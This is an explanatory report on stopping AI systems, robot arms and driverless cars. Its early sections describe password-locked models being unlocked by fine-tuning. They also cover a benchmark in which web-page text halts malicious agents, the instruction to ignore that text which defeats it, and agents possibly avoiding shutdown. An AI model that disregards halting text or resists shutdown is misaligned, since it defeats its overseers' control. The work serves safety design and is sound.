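Developers can lock weights with a key in two ways, which differ greatly in strength. One is to encrypt the file, which makes the weights unusable without the key, and further training can't recover them. But the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the machine holds an unlocked copy while the model runs. Withholding the key therefore prevents the next start but doesn't stop the current run. To stop a running model, the lock has to require the key again at intervals, as the operating licences for chips do, and the unlocked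 copy has to stay inside hardware that its owner can't read. In practice, this method therefore depends on keys held in the chip.

The other way is to train the lock into the model, so that it performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. The weights are not encrypted, and the model still has the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. Such a lock may deter a casual user, but it won't stop someone who can retrain the model.

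An encrypted lock does well on the placement test because it needs no cooperation and the model can't start if the key is lost. But a single leak of the unlocked weights makes the lock permanently useless, since the leaked copy needs no key.

### Text that tells an agent to halt

All of these stops have to be in place before anything goes wrong. When a stranger's agent starts collecting personal data from a website, the site's owner can't reach the agent's model or server, but can control what the agent reads on the site. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can make such an agent stop. The text is outside the model, but this is still a model-internal stop because whether it works depends on how the model responds.

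The benchmark has 550 prompts across seven test websites. Each prompt asks an agent to do something harmful, such as harassing people or scanning a site for weaknesses. The stopping text is always on the second page the agent visits, so every agent that hasn't already refused the task sees it, which won't be true on the real web. A run counts as halted only if the agent stops as soon as it encounters the text.

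Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of text. The most effective, which an automated search selected from 100 candidates, halted an average of 47.1% of the runs that reached it. A handwritten command halted 46.3%, a legal notice 22.6%, and a string of characters optimised on a different model 3.7%.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of runs that the automatically selected text halted, excluding tasks that the agent refused before seeing that text.

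| Model | Ordinary agent | Agent that also sees images of the page | Agent told to ignore such text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.8 | 91.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 98.1 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 47.8 | 65.1 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 1.3 |

Grok-4.3 has the more impressive figures of the top two models. Without the stopping text, it completed 92.7% of the harmful tasks, so it would rarely have stopped by itself. GPT-5.2 completed only 37.8% without it, so some of its halts may be refusals that would have happened anyway. But its written reasoning cited the text in about 90% of the ordinary agent's halts, so the text probably caused most of them. Each figure comes from a single benchmark run, so small differences between models mean little.

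The right-hand column is the most important for security. Whoever sets up a malicious agent can tell it to ignore stopping text, and that instruction alone cut how often the text stopped GPT-5.2 from 83% to under 19%. Criminals also plant instructions in web pages to hijack other people's agents, so developers are training models to disregard instructions from such sources. This training will presumably also make agents more likely to ignore stopping text.

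The stopping text also disrupts harmless agents. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 legitimate tasks. The agents completed 78.7% of them when the pages contained no stopping text, 22.0% with the automatically selected text, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the handwritten command.

Suppose 1,000 GPT-5.2 agents visit a site and one is malicious. The selected text would prevent the other 999 from completing about 566 tasks they would otherwise finish, and would have a roughly even chance of halting the malicious one. That chance is the text's average across the three GPT-5.2 columns, counting early refusals as misses. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages and bulk downloads. This would reduce the damage, but a site that can identify its sensitive pages can also protect them with a login or a request limit, neither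 of which depends on the agent's cooperation.

### Whether "architectural" is the right word

The word "architectural" can mislead when applied to a model's trained tendency to stop, because it suggests something fixed in the system's structure, like a relay in a circuit. An engineer can find a relay on a diagram, measure its contacts and expect it to work the same way next year unless it wears out. The trained tendency is spread across billions of weights, and nobody can identify the part that produces it. Testing shows only how the model responded in the situations tested.

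Researchers disagree about how well a test predicts a model's behaviour in other situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in some situations unlike its training. They assumed that goals that fit the training equally well are equally likely. Thorstad rejects this assumption because modern models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. His argument is stronger for typical behaviour, but emergencies are rarely typical, and a model that behaves well in most new cases could still fail in an emergency.

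Further training can also remove the disposition, by accident or on purpose. KILLBENCH included a published version of Qwen3.5 that someone had altered to remove its refusals. The legal notice halted about 14% of runs with the ordinary Qwen3.6 agent and 0.2% with the altered model, though the comparison is rough because the two are different releases. The automatically selected text still halted 39.5% of the altered model's runs, so retraining can destroy one response and leave a similar one largely intact. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that passed its shutdown tests will still pass them after an update.

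The term "model-internal" fits encrypted weights reasonably well, since the lock is a definite mechanism that an engineer can examine. A probe is a software stop with a sensor inside the model. Circuit breakers and passwords trained into the weights are learned behaviour. Willingness to halt is also learned, and "behavioural" would be a more accurate name for it. It is still worth having because an agent that stops when asked needs the other stops less often. But a specification should treat it only as a way to reduce that need, and should require at least one stop that works when the model doesn't cooperate.

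## Stopping a robot

Industrial robot arms already have stops that work independently of the program that moves the arm, and manufacturers publish their stopping times. The main difficulty is momentum, because an arm keeps moving for a few tenths of a second after the order to stop and could hit someone walking towards it.

### From the button to the brake

Suppose a worker presses the emergency stop beside an arm that is swinging a heavy part across a table. Details vary between manufacturers, but a category 1 stop, which brakes the arm under power and then removes the power, usually goes like this:

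1. The button opens two contacts, each with its own wire to a safety controller. If one contact has welded shut, the other still gives the order.
2. The safety controller detects that the current has stopped. It typically has two processors that do the same work and compare results. If only one wire has gone dead, it stops the arm anyway and blocks a restart until someone has dealt with the fault.
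3. The safety controller tells the ordinary motion controller to brake, starts a timer and checks that the joints are slowing down.
4. When the arm is still, or the timer runs out, the safety controller triggers safe torque off, so the motors can't push any more.
5. The brakes lose their current, and springs clamp them onto the joints.
6. Sensors in the joints confirm that nothing is moving. The stop then stays latched until someone resets it.

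The button, the torque cut-off and the brakes are hardware. The safety controller runs software that an independent body has assessed and certified for this purpose. Only the braking in step 3 relies on the arm's ordinary software, and the timer limits the harm if that software has failed. A category 0 stop skips step 3.

The emergency stop button doesn't do the same thing on every robot arm. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek et al., 2022) compares the stops on three arms. On the UR10e, a light arm from the Danish company Universal Robots, the emergency stop is a category 1 stop that keeps the arm on its planned path. A second input, the safeguard stop, triggers a category 2 stop. The arm uses category 0 only when it exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault. Universal Robots (2018) adds that an emergency stop can be category 2 in exceptional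 cases. ISO 13850 doesn't allow this, so a buyer should ask which category each input triggers.

Sensors can stop a robot through the same inputs as a stop button. Svarny and colleagues fitted their robot arms with AIRSKIN, a commercial cover made of air-filled pads. A touch raises the pressure inside a pad, and a puncture lowers it. Either change opens the contacts on two safety channels and stops the arm, so the arm does not keep running with a punctured pad.

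Certificates for these systems use the word "category" in another sense. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* (2026), the testing company TÜV Rheinland has certified all the safety functions on its arms to "PLd Category 3". PLd is a grade of reliability, and Category 3 is a circuit structure in which no single fault disables the function. According to Universal Robots (2019), only the emergency stop had this structure in the previous generation of arms. The other safety functions, including the speed limit, were Category 2, in which the system tests itself at intervals and a fault between tests can go unnoticed.

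### Stopping times and distances

ISO 10218-1, the part of the international robot safety standard that applies to manufacturers, sets out how to report stopping times and distances. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* defines stopping time as the time from the stop signal until the whole arm is still, which excludes the time a person or sensor takes to notice the danger. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* gives the usual measurement conditions as 100%, 66% and 33% of the maximum speed, load and reach, with one joint moving at a time.

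The table gives ABB's own results for the base joint of two arms at maximum speed, with each arm stretched out and carrying its maximum load of 7 kg. The last column converts the angle into the approximate distance the end of the arm travels. The figures for the smaller arm come from ABB's *Product specification* (2021), which follows the stop categories of the electrical standard and doesn't cite ISO 10218-1 for these tests. Those for the larger arm come from ABB's *Product specification* (2023).

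| Arm | Type of stop | Time | Angle | Travel at full reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB 1200, 0.7 m reach | Category 0 | 0.23 s | 36° | 0.44 m |
| IRB 1200, 0.7 m reach | Category 1 | 0.43 s | 75° | 0.92 m |
| IRB 1200, 0.7 m reach | Mains failure | 0.25 s | 49° | 0.60 m |
| CRB 1300, 1.4 m reach | Category 0 | 0.40 s | 55° | 1.35 m |

On the IRB 1200, cutting the power stopped the arm in about half the time of a controlled stop. The arm has brakes that clamp when they lose power, so it doesn't coast to rest as a spindle can. The controlled stop takes longer, probably because the controller limits the strain on the gears and keeps the joints synchronized.

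However, a category 0 stop is less predictable. ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for another arm, the IRB 1090, warns that the stopping distance can vary with the individual brakes and the friction in the joints. Each joint stops as fast as its own brake allows, so the arm can leave its programmed path. ABB says the arm deviates less in a category 1 stop. Deviation matters when the arm is reaching into a machine or working close to someone's head.

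Cutting the power can also take longer to stop an arm than braking with the motors. Many joint brakes are mainly meant to hold a stationary arm, and they take a moment to close. If the arm is lowering a heavy load, the brakes have to overcome gravity as well as momentum. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez et al., 2022) reports an average of about 64 milliseconds for a category 2 stop on a small UR3 arm, while the manual gives 400 milliseconds for a stop that cuts the power. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers slowed the arm to half speed before stopping it and didn't measure the power cut. ABB notes that which category takes longer depends on the load, speed, application and wear.

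In real movements, a robot can take longer to stop than the published figures suggest. ABB and Doosan warn that stopping distance can grow when several joints move together. According to ABB, a joint that is speeding up when the stop begins keeps accelerating during a short delay. ABB's *New braking distance simulator improves safety and reduces robotic cell footprint* claims that robots can come to rest outside their safety zones, "sometimes by several meters". ABB was promoting software that predicts stopping distances, so it had an interest in making the problem sound large.

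An owner can measure an arm without access to its controller. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, did this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ran a robot past a light-beam sensor at speeds up to 2 m/s and recorded where it came to rest each time. With a steady deceleration, the stopping distance is

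distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Fitting this curve to the resting positions gave a reaction time of 0.113 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s². The robot needs about 8 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s and about 63 cm from 2 m/s, nearly eight times as far for four times the speed. Repeating the test every year would help an owner find the cause of a longer stop, since slow electronics increase the reaction time and worn brakes reduce the deceleration.

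Buyers should also check which edition of ISO 10218-1 a manufacturer has used. Doosan and Epson cite the 2011 edition. ISO published a major revision in February 2025, and Universal Robots says it aims to be certified under the new edition by January 2027.

### The separation distance

If a robot has no fence, it has to stop before an approaching person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share their workspace with people, gives the minimum distance at which the stop must begin:

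S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated the protective separation distance, which is how far a robot must be from a person to stop before contact. They used a KUKA arm moving at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds. The specification, ISO/TS 15066, assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation |
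|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks before the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.43) = 0.85 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot moves while braking | 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.22 m |
| C | How far someone can reach into the monitored area undetected | 0 |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0 |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | 0.0001 m |
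| S | Total | 1.17 m |

The person's walking accounts for almost three-quarters of the distance. Stopping the robot 0.1 seconds sooner would cut the distance by 16 cm of walking and 5 cm of robot travel, so a faster stop helps even when the robot moves slowly.

The result is optimistic in several ways. Svarny and colleagues calculated the 0.43 seconds from the deceleration they had set. They also used the robot's average speed while braking, though they acknowledged that the specification is stricter. At the full speed of 1 m/s, the total is 1.38 m. They set the error in the person's position to zero in the formula. They allowed separately for the size of the body around each point their camera tracked, which raised the distance to 1.28 m for the nose and 1.33 m for the wrist. The formula also doesn't allow for someone who runs or stumbles towards the robot.

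*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021) gives a much smaller distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e moving at 5 m/s, before adding sensor errors. The calculation assumes that the arm stops within 100 milliseconds and 50 mm. But under steady braking, an arm that goes from 5 m/s to rest in 100 milliseconds travels 250 mm. To meet both limits, it would have to move at no more than about 1 m/s.

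These assumptions correspond to settings on the arm. The UR10e's safety functions limit its stopping time and stopping distance, so the arm has to move slowly enough to stop within both limits. Its second most restrictive preset allows 300 milliseconds and 0.3 m, and its least restrictive allows one second and 2 m. A person walks 1.6 m in one second, so switching to a less restrictive preset without moving the sensors could make a safe workplace dangerous.

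### Tests with a mannequin and with people

The NIST team tested the formula by pushing a mannequin on a rolling platform towards a robot that was moving back and forth over about 2 m. Two laser scanners 0.4 m above the floor tracked the mannequin's legs, and separate infrared cameras recorded the positions of the robot and the mannequin. The robot had to stop before its centre was within 1.15 m of the mannequin's, a margin that allowed for their size and for measurement errors. It stopped in time at 0.5 and 1 m/s. At 2 m/s, it was still moving when the mannequin reached the limit. Szabo and colleagues thought this might be due to errors in the mannequin's measured position.

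Detecting the mannequin took 0.251 seconds, and the robot took another 0.113 seconds to react. At 2 m/s, the robot travels 0.73 m in that time and another 0.40 m while braking, so faster electronics could save more distance than stronger brakes. Szabo and colleagues say the delays were too long for a real application. The scanner data passed through several network links that they hadn't optimised, and the robot's controller ran the stop as a low-priority task.

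The scanners also had blind spots. One person could block the scanners' view of another, and the software ignored places where it had recorded a fixed object. If staff moved a conveyor and forgot to make a new recording, someone could walk undetected through the space where the conveyor had been.

*An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer et al., 2024) examines how much work is lost under different stopping methods. In the experiment, 27 volunteers aged 22 to 40 walked back and forth beside a Franka Emika arm while it repeated a task that takes 30 seconds without interruption. A depth camera tracked each volunteer, and a controller checked their distance from the arm 20 times a second, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 8 cm between checks.

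Each volunteer repeated the walk with three methods, in random order, without knowing which was in use. The first continuously recalculated the shortest stop the arm could make from its current position and speed. The second chose the shortest workable time from a fixed list, and the third always assumed the worst case. The table gives the averages.

| | Recalculated stop | Stop chosen from a list | Worst-case stop |
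|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 0.17 s | 0.20 s | 0.40 s |
| Radius of safety zone | 0.46–0.47 m | 0.60–0.62 m | 1.75 m |
| Time to finish the task | 35.5 s | 42.5 s | 90.4 s |
| Share of time the arm stood still | 15.8% | 21.8% | 65.0% |
| Number of stops | 7.3 | 16.3 | 20.1 |

The worst-case method roughly tripled the task time. Few factories would accept that, and staff might be tempted to shrink the zone or switch off the monitoring, so a more precise calculation can improve safety as well as output. In a second test, with volunteers walking around the table, the average task time fell from 55.4 seconds with the list method to 45.8 seconds with the recalculated stop.

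But these were planned stops under the arm's own software, and Scalera and colleagues measured productivity, not how often the system failed to protect someone. The volunteers walked at a steady pace along a marked path, so the results don't show how the system would respond if someone lunged for a falling part.

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues measured detection errors. They mounted a camera 3.45 m above a UR3 robot arm and trained a neural network to find people from above. The arm ran at full speed when nobody was near, at half speed when someone came within 1.55 m, and stopped when someone came within 0.8 m. The average stopping time was 63.7 milliseconds with one person present and 76.2 with two. They calculated that a person who crossed the boundary while the arm was fully extended would reach it in 85.8 milliseconds, and concluded that the robot was guaranteed to stop in time.

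The evidence doesn't guarantee that the arm will always stop in time. The stopping times are averages over 20 zone changes per test, and they exclude the time the camera took, because the clock started only when the system sent out the person's position. A second person added 12.5 milliseconds. If a third added the same amount, the average would be 88.7 milliseconds and the arm would stop too late, although the arm never reached full extension in the actual task, which leaves some extra margin. The more serious problem is that the system identified only 91.5% of the people in the stop zone in its test video, and the arm doesn't stop at all for someone the camera misses.

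### Stopping after contact

The specification also allows a robot to touch people if it moves slowly enough for the impact to be tolerable. The maximum speed against a trapped body part is

v = F ÷ √(k × m)

where *F* is the highest permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *m* is the effective mass of the robot. For a UR10e that strikes the back of a hand, *F* is 280 newtons, *k* is 75,000 newtons per metre and *m* is 15 kg, which gives 0.26 m/s. After half a second, the permitted force falls to 140 newtons, so if the hand may stay trapped, the maximum speed is 0.13 m/s.

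Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues tested how the type of stop changes the force of a collision, making 2,250 measurements with an instrument that imitates a hand. When the instrument couldn't move away, pads that triggered the UR10e's category 2 stop reduced the peak force by an average of 10% compared with the bare arm. When the same pads triggered the emergency stop, they reduced it by 56%. The arm reacted about equally fast in both cases, so the difference came from how it stopped.

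After the emergency stop, the arm held its position and kept pressing on the instrument instead of bouncing back. The force stayed below 140 newtons, but a trapped person would still need someone to free them.

On a KUKA iiwa arm, cutting the power immediately (a category 0 stop) worked best. With the arm's own collision sensing set to a category 1 stop, pads that triggered a category 0 stop reduced the peak force by 67%, compared with about 35% for pads that triggered a category 1 stop. However, the pad manufacturer advises against using category 0 because frequent stops of this kind could damage the robot.

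Some arms are unsafe in a collision even with soft pads and a quick stop. The third arm weighed about 255 kg, and its collision force in one direction exceeded the instrument's 500-newton limit at speeds above 0.3 m/s. In one collision at 0.4 m/s, the arm pushed the supporting table out of place despite a category 2 stop.

### Wireless stops

A mobile robot can't stay wired to a button on the wall, so operators often carry a transmitter with a stop button. To make the stop fail-safe, the transmitter sends a message many times a second that lets the robot keep running, and a watchdog on the robot stops it if these messages cease. A flat transmitter battery or radio interference therefore stops the robot instead of disabling the button. Each message carries a number and a checksum, so the receiver can reject old or damaged ones.

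Designers have to choose how long the watchdog waits before stopping the robot. Suppose the transmitter sends a message every 20 milliseconds and the radio link loses 1% of them at random. If the robot stops after two missing messages in a row, it will stop needlessly about 144 times in an eight-hour shift. If it waits for three, that falls to one or two. If it waits for five, it will stop needlessly about once in 7,000 shifts and still detect a lost link within about 100 milliseconds.

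Real interference causes losses in bursts, for example when a forklift passes between the transmitter and the robot. A burst of 200 milliseconds would stop the robot at any of these settings. The designer can lengthen the timeout to half a second, but the separation distance must then allow for that time, because the link may fail just as someone presses the button. For the KUKA arm at 1 m/s, the half second would add 0.8 m of walking and 0.5 m of robot travel, raising the total from 1.17 m to 2.47 m. A better radio link or a slower robot may be better than a longer timeout.

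The quarter of a second NIST measured for detection included network delay, so the advertised interval between messages is a poor guide to the total delay. A buyer should ask for the longest delay measured from pressing the button to the start of braking, and repeat the test on site with other radio equipment running. A transmitter that is switched off or paired with another robot can look just like one that works, so a light that confirms the connection helps. The robot should also have a wired button on its body.

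### Robots that fall when the power goes

A robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once its brakes engage. A humanoid robot may not be, because it stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. Even if brakes lock every joint, it will topple unless its weight is over its feet. A four-legged robot with all its feet on the ground has a better chance of staying upright.

The fall itself is dangerous. If a rigid robot 1.7 m tall with evenly distributed mass toppled over, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. A robot whose knees buckled would probably land more slowly, but it could still injure anyone it hit.

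The natural solution is a category 1 stop in which the robot crouches or kneels and then switches off. But lowering depends on the legs, the battery, the balance sensors and the balancing software, any of which may be the reason for the stop. As with an arm, a timer should cut the power if the robot hasn't reached the ground in time, so the designer still has to plan for a fall. If lowering takes two seconds, a person can walk 3.2 m in that time. A cautious separation distance would include those 3.2 m, any distance the robot covers while lowering itself, and its full height in case it falls towards the person.

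No finished international standard specifically covers robots that need active control to keep their balance. ISO lists ISO 25785-1, on industrial robots of this kind, as a committee draft open for consultation. The draft covers robots with legs or wheels that could become unstable without power. Its public summary contains no stopping distances or instructions for how a robot should lower itself. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, is planned.

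The draft also applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, too. Until a standard exists, a buyer should ask the manufacturer for stopping times and distances measured at full walking speed, with a load, on a slope, and with the power cut halfway through a step. Published figures for robot arms can't replace these measurements, because an arm on a fixed base can't fall.

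### When the AI planner is wrong

If an AI model controlling the arm plans a movement through a spot where a worker is standing, the emergency stop still works because the signal from the button to the brakes doesn't pass through the model. The model can keep sending commands, but the drives can't act on them. Even in a category 1 stop, which relies on the motion controller for braking, the timer cuts the power independently of the model.

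The planner can still increase the arm's stopping distance by the movements it chooses before the stop. In a fixed program, an engineer can measure the stopping distance at each point. A planner that generates new movements may combine several joints at full speed and full reach, which the published stopping distances for single joints don't cover. The safety controller should therefore enforce limits on speed and position, regardless of the planner's commands. ABB's SafeMove supervises both and triggers a category 0 or category 1 stop when the arm exceeds a limit.

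AI can also re-enter the stop chain through the sensors. In the UR3 experiment, a neural network decided whether anyone was close enough to require a stop, so its mistakes had the same effect as a broken stop button. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, who also used a neural network to find people, state that their system is not safety-rated and can perform only a category 2 stop. Such a system can reduce unnecessary stops, but a certified scanner or a touch-sensitive cover should be able to stop the arm without it.

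Stopping the arm doesn't remove every hazard. A gripper that needs power to hold its load may drop it, and a hot tool stays hot. The planner may also keep its old plan in memory and could resume it after a restart. The reset procedure should clear that plan and make the planner check the workplace again before the arm moves.

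## Stopping an autonomous vehicle

A small robot arm can stop in less than half a second, but a car at city speed needs about two seconds, whichever kill switch is used. The table uses the stopping-distance formula that NIST fitted to its robot, with 0.4 seconds allowed for the computer to send the braking command and the brakes to build up pressure. A deceleration of 8 m/s² is an emergency stop on a dry road, and 4 m/s² is firm braking.

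| Speed | Deceleration | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² | 18 m | 2.1 s |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 30 m | 3.9 s |
| 110 km/h | 8 m/s² | 71 m | 4.2 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 m/s² | 129 m | 8.0 s |

On ice, where a car might decelerate at only 1 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h takes about 102 m. The table also leaves out the time a person takes to order the stop. If a remote operator needs two seconds to notice a problem and press a button, a car at 110 km/h travels another 61 m.

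A car travelling at motorway speed could roll for a kilometre or more on a level road after a category 0 stop cuts power to its motor. A kill switch for a car therefore has to apply the brakes, and most cars need electrical power to do that without a driver. Heavy lorries are an exception, because springs clamp their parking brakes when air pressure is lost.

### Injuries from sudden stops

Stopping a vehicle as quickly as possible can endanger its passengers. In February 2020, a passenger on a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, fell from a seat when the shuttle braked suddenly from about 11 km/h. The passenger wasn't wearing a seat belt, and a stop from that speed takes only a metre or so. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), then suspended passenger service on all 16 shuttles in the country made by the same manufacturer, EasyMile.

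People in vehicles behind the car are also at risk. Suppose a driver follows an autonomous car at 110 km/h with a gap of one second, or about 31 m, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the driver hits the autonomous car at a closing speed of about 43 km/h. If the autonomous car brakes at 4 m/s² and the driver still brakes at 8 m/s², the gap never falls below about 22 m. Gentler braking is therefore better when the car is stopping because of a fault and nothing is in its way. UN rules from 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems set 4 m/s² as the target limit when a car stops because its driver hasn't taken over.

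NHTSA investigated hard braking by robotaxis from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and linked it to ten crashes, some of which caused injuries. Cruise changed the software in a 2024 recall.

Making a car slower to brake can be worse than letting it stop unnecessarily. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency before it braked, because false alarms had caused too many sudden stops. The car covered about 19 m in that second. Uber was relying on a safety driver to intervene, but she was looking away from the road.

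### Where the car should stop

Engineers call the safe state for an automated vehicle the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the vehicle should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The new UN rules call it the "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate because a stopped car may still be in danger.

The car has three main ways of reaching it:

| Action | What still has to work | Main danger |
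|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes and some power | Traffic from behind, blocked emergency vehicles |
| Pull over | Also steering and a view to the side | A collision while changing lanes |
| Drive on to an exit or car park | Nearly everything, perhaps at lower speed | Another failure on the way |

Stopping in lane requires the least from a damaged car, so it has to be available as a last resort. But the danger grows the longer the car stays there. If it waits 20 minutes for help and another vehicle approaches every five seconds, 240 drivers have to avoid it. If one in 10,000 fails to do so, the chance of a collision is about 2.4%. A 30-second move to the shoulder is safer unless it is more likely than that to cause an equally serious crash.

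A car that has lost its main cameras may be unable to change lanes safely, and a car on fire shouldn't continue to the next exit. The designer therefore has to link each type of fault to the actions the car can still perform safely. The software also has to identify the fault correctly, or it may choose a manoeuvre that is safe only in other circumstances.

### Backup brakes, steering, power and computing

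In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup if the power assistance for the brakes fails, because pressing the pedal hard still slows the car. Safety standards require a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 m when its brakes are working, and within 168 m when part of the hydraulic system has failed. In a driverless car nobody can press the pedal, so a second device has to apply the brakes.

A typical design duplicates four things:

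1. **Computing.** A second computer monitors the main one and can bring the car to a stop. In some designs, the main computer constantly sends it a short path to follow if the main computer fails.
2. **Braking.** Two separately controlled devices can each build up pressure in the brakes. One is often the pump that already prevents skidding. An electric parking brake then holds the car still.
3. **Steering.** The steering motor has two sets of windings and two controllers, so half of it can still turn the wheels.
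4. **Power.** Two batteries supply separate circuits, and a switch disconnects a circuit that has a short so that it doesn't drain the other.

A backup computer can be simpler than the main system. With only a stored path and a few simple sensors, it can stop the car in its lane within a few seconds. To pull over across two lanes, it needs its own view of the road, because the maneuver takes longer and the stored path may no longer suit the traffic. A vehicle with "redundant braking" may therefore be unable to reach the shoulder after losing its main computer, so a buyer has to ask about that separately.

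Duplicate parts can also share a weakness. Two brake controllers that run the same faulty code may fail together, and so may two power circuits that pass through the same connector. Backup brakes don't help if the software releases working brakes at the wrong moment.

### Who can trigger the stop

Only the vehicle's own fault detection can trigger a stop fast enough for most emergencies on the road. The other triggers matter more when the car has missed a problem or has already stopped.

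| Trigger | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's fault detection | Sensors and software that recognise the fault | The software misreads what happened |
| Passenger | A control that works without outside help | The button only places a call, and nobody answers |
| Remote operator | A mobile connection, enough staff and a clear view | Many cars need help at once |
| First responder | Access to the car, training and authority | The officer can't find or operate the control |

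A passenger may be the first to notice that something is wrong, but may not be able to judge where it is safe to stop. A passenger's stop button should therefore make the car pull over if it can. The button shouldn't rely on the mobile network, because the fault that stops the car may also cut the connection.

Remote staff can help a car without driving it. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, they answer queries from the driving software, according to a report in Cyprus Mail. This avoids steering over a delayed video link, but the car may wait in the road until someone answers. A wireless watchdog, like the ones on mobile robots, would detect a lost connection, but if it stopped the car in its lane every time the signal dropped, the car could get stuck in a tunnel.

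First responders often need a car to move rather than stop. A 2024 California law, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, lets emergency officials tell robotaxi companies to keep their fleets out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. In a large fire, this works better than a stop command, which could leave a car blocking a fire engine's route.

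The US defence research agency DARPA used two kinds of remote stop in its 2004 and 2005 Grand Challenge races for driverless vehicles. Each vehicle carried a radio receiver that could put it into one of three states. "Run" let it drive, "pause" made it brake and wait with its engine running, and "disable" stopped it and shut off the engine until someone restarted it by hand. During the 2005 race, officials twice paused Stanley, Stanford University's winning car, to keep it from getting too close to a slower competitor. With only a "disable" command, they would have had to choose between ending Stanley's race and risking a collision.

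In DARPA's desert race, officials followed each vehicle in another car so they could see whether it was safe to stop it. A robotaxi company may have one operator for many cars, and it also needs a "pull over" command, which the race did not require.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then drove on with her underneath it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the collision. Their reports, which Cruise published in January 2024, describe this sequence:

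1. A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of the robotaxi in the next lane.
2. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped.
3. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. The programmed response to that was to pull over.
4. The robotaxi dragged her about 6 m, at up to about 12 km/h.
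5. It stopped for good when the software detected unusual wheel movement and treated it as a fault in the car.

The woman was seriously injured. A camera recorded her legs while the car dragged her, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car.

The brakes and steering worked, but the "hold" link of the stop chain failed because the car left a safe stopped state based on a wrong diagnosis. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, but after hitting a person, the car should stay where it is until someone has checked underneath it.

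Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after more kinds of collision. As a result, a car that has only hit a traffic cone may block a lane. But delaying traffic is much less serious than dragging someone, so the software should require strong evidence before it moves the car.

A remote operator would have had almost no time to intervene, because the car drove off within moments of stopping. A rule requiring an operator's permission before the car moved again would have kept it still without anyone having to react quickly. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit to operate without drivers, and the company eventually closed its robotaxi service. California's motor vehicle regulator also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging.

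### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo cars stopped at or in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) attributed the problem to a backlog of requests to remote staff. At some dark lights, the software asks staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. From about 5 p.m., requests arrived faster than staff could handle them. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas.

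A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive five. If a blackout raises demand to 12 a minute, the queue grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to join waits six minutes. A team large enough to handle independent problems can be far too small when one event affects every car. This is a common-cause failure, even though every car and staff member may be working as intended.

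Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time operating in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, an average of nearly two per car and at least 53 hours in total. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, so fewer than 64 ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move by hand.

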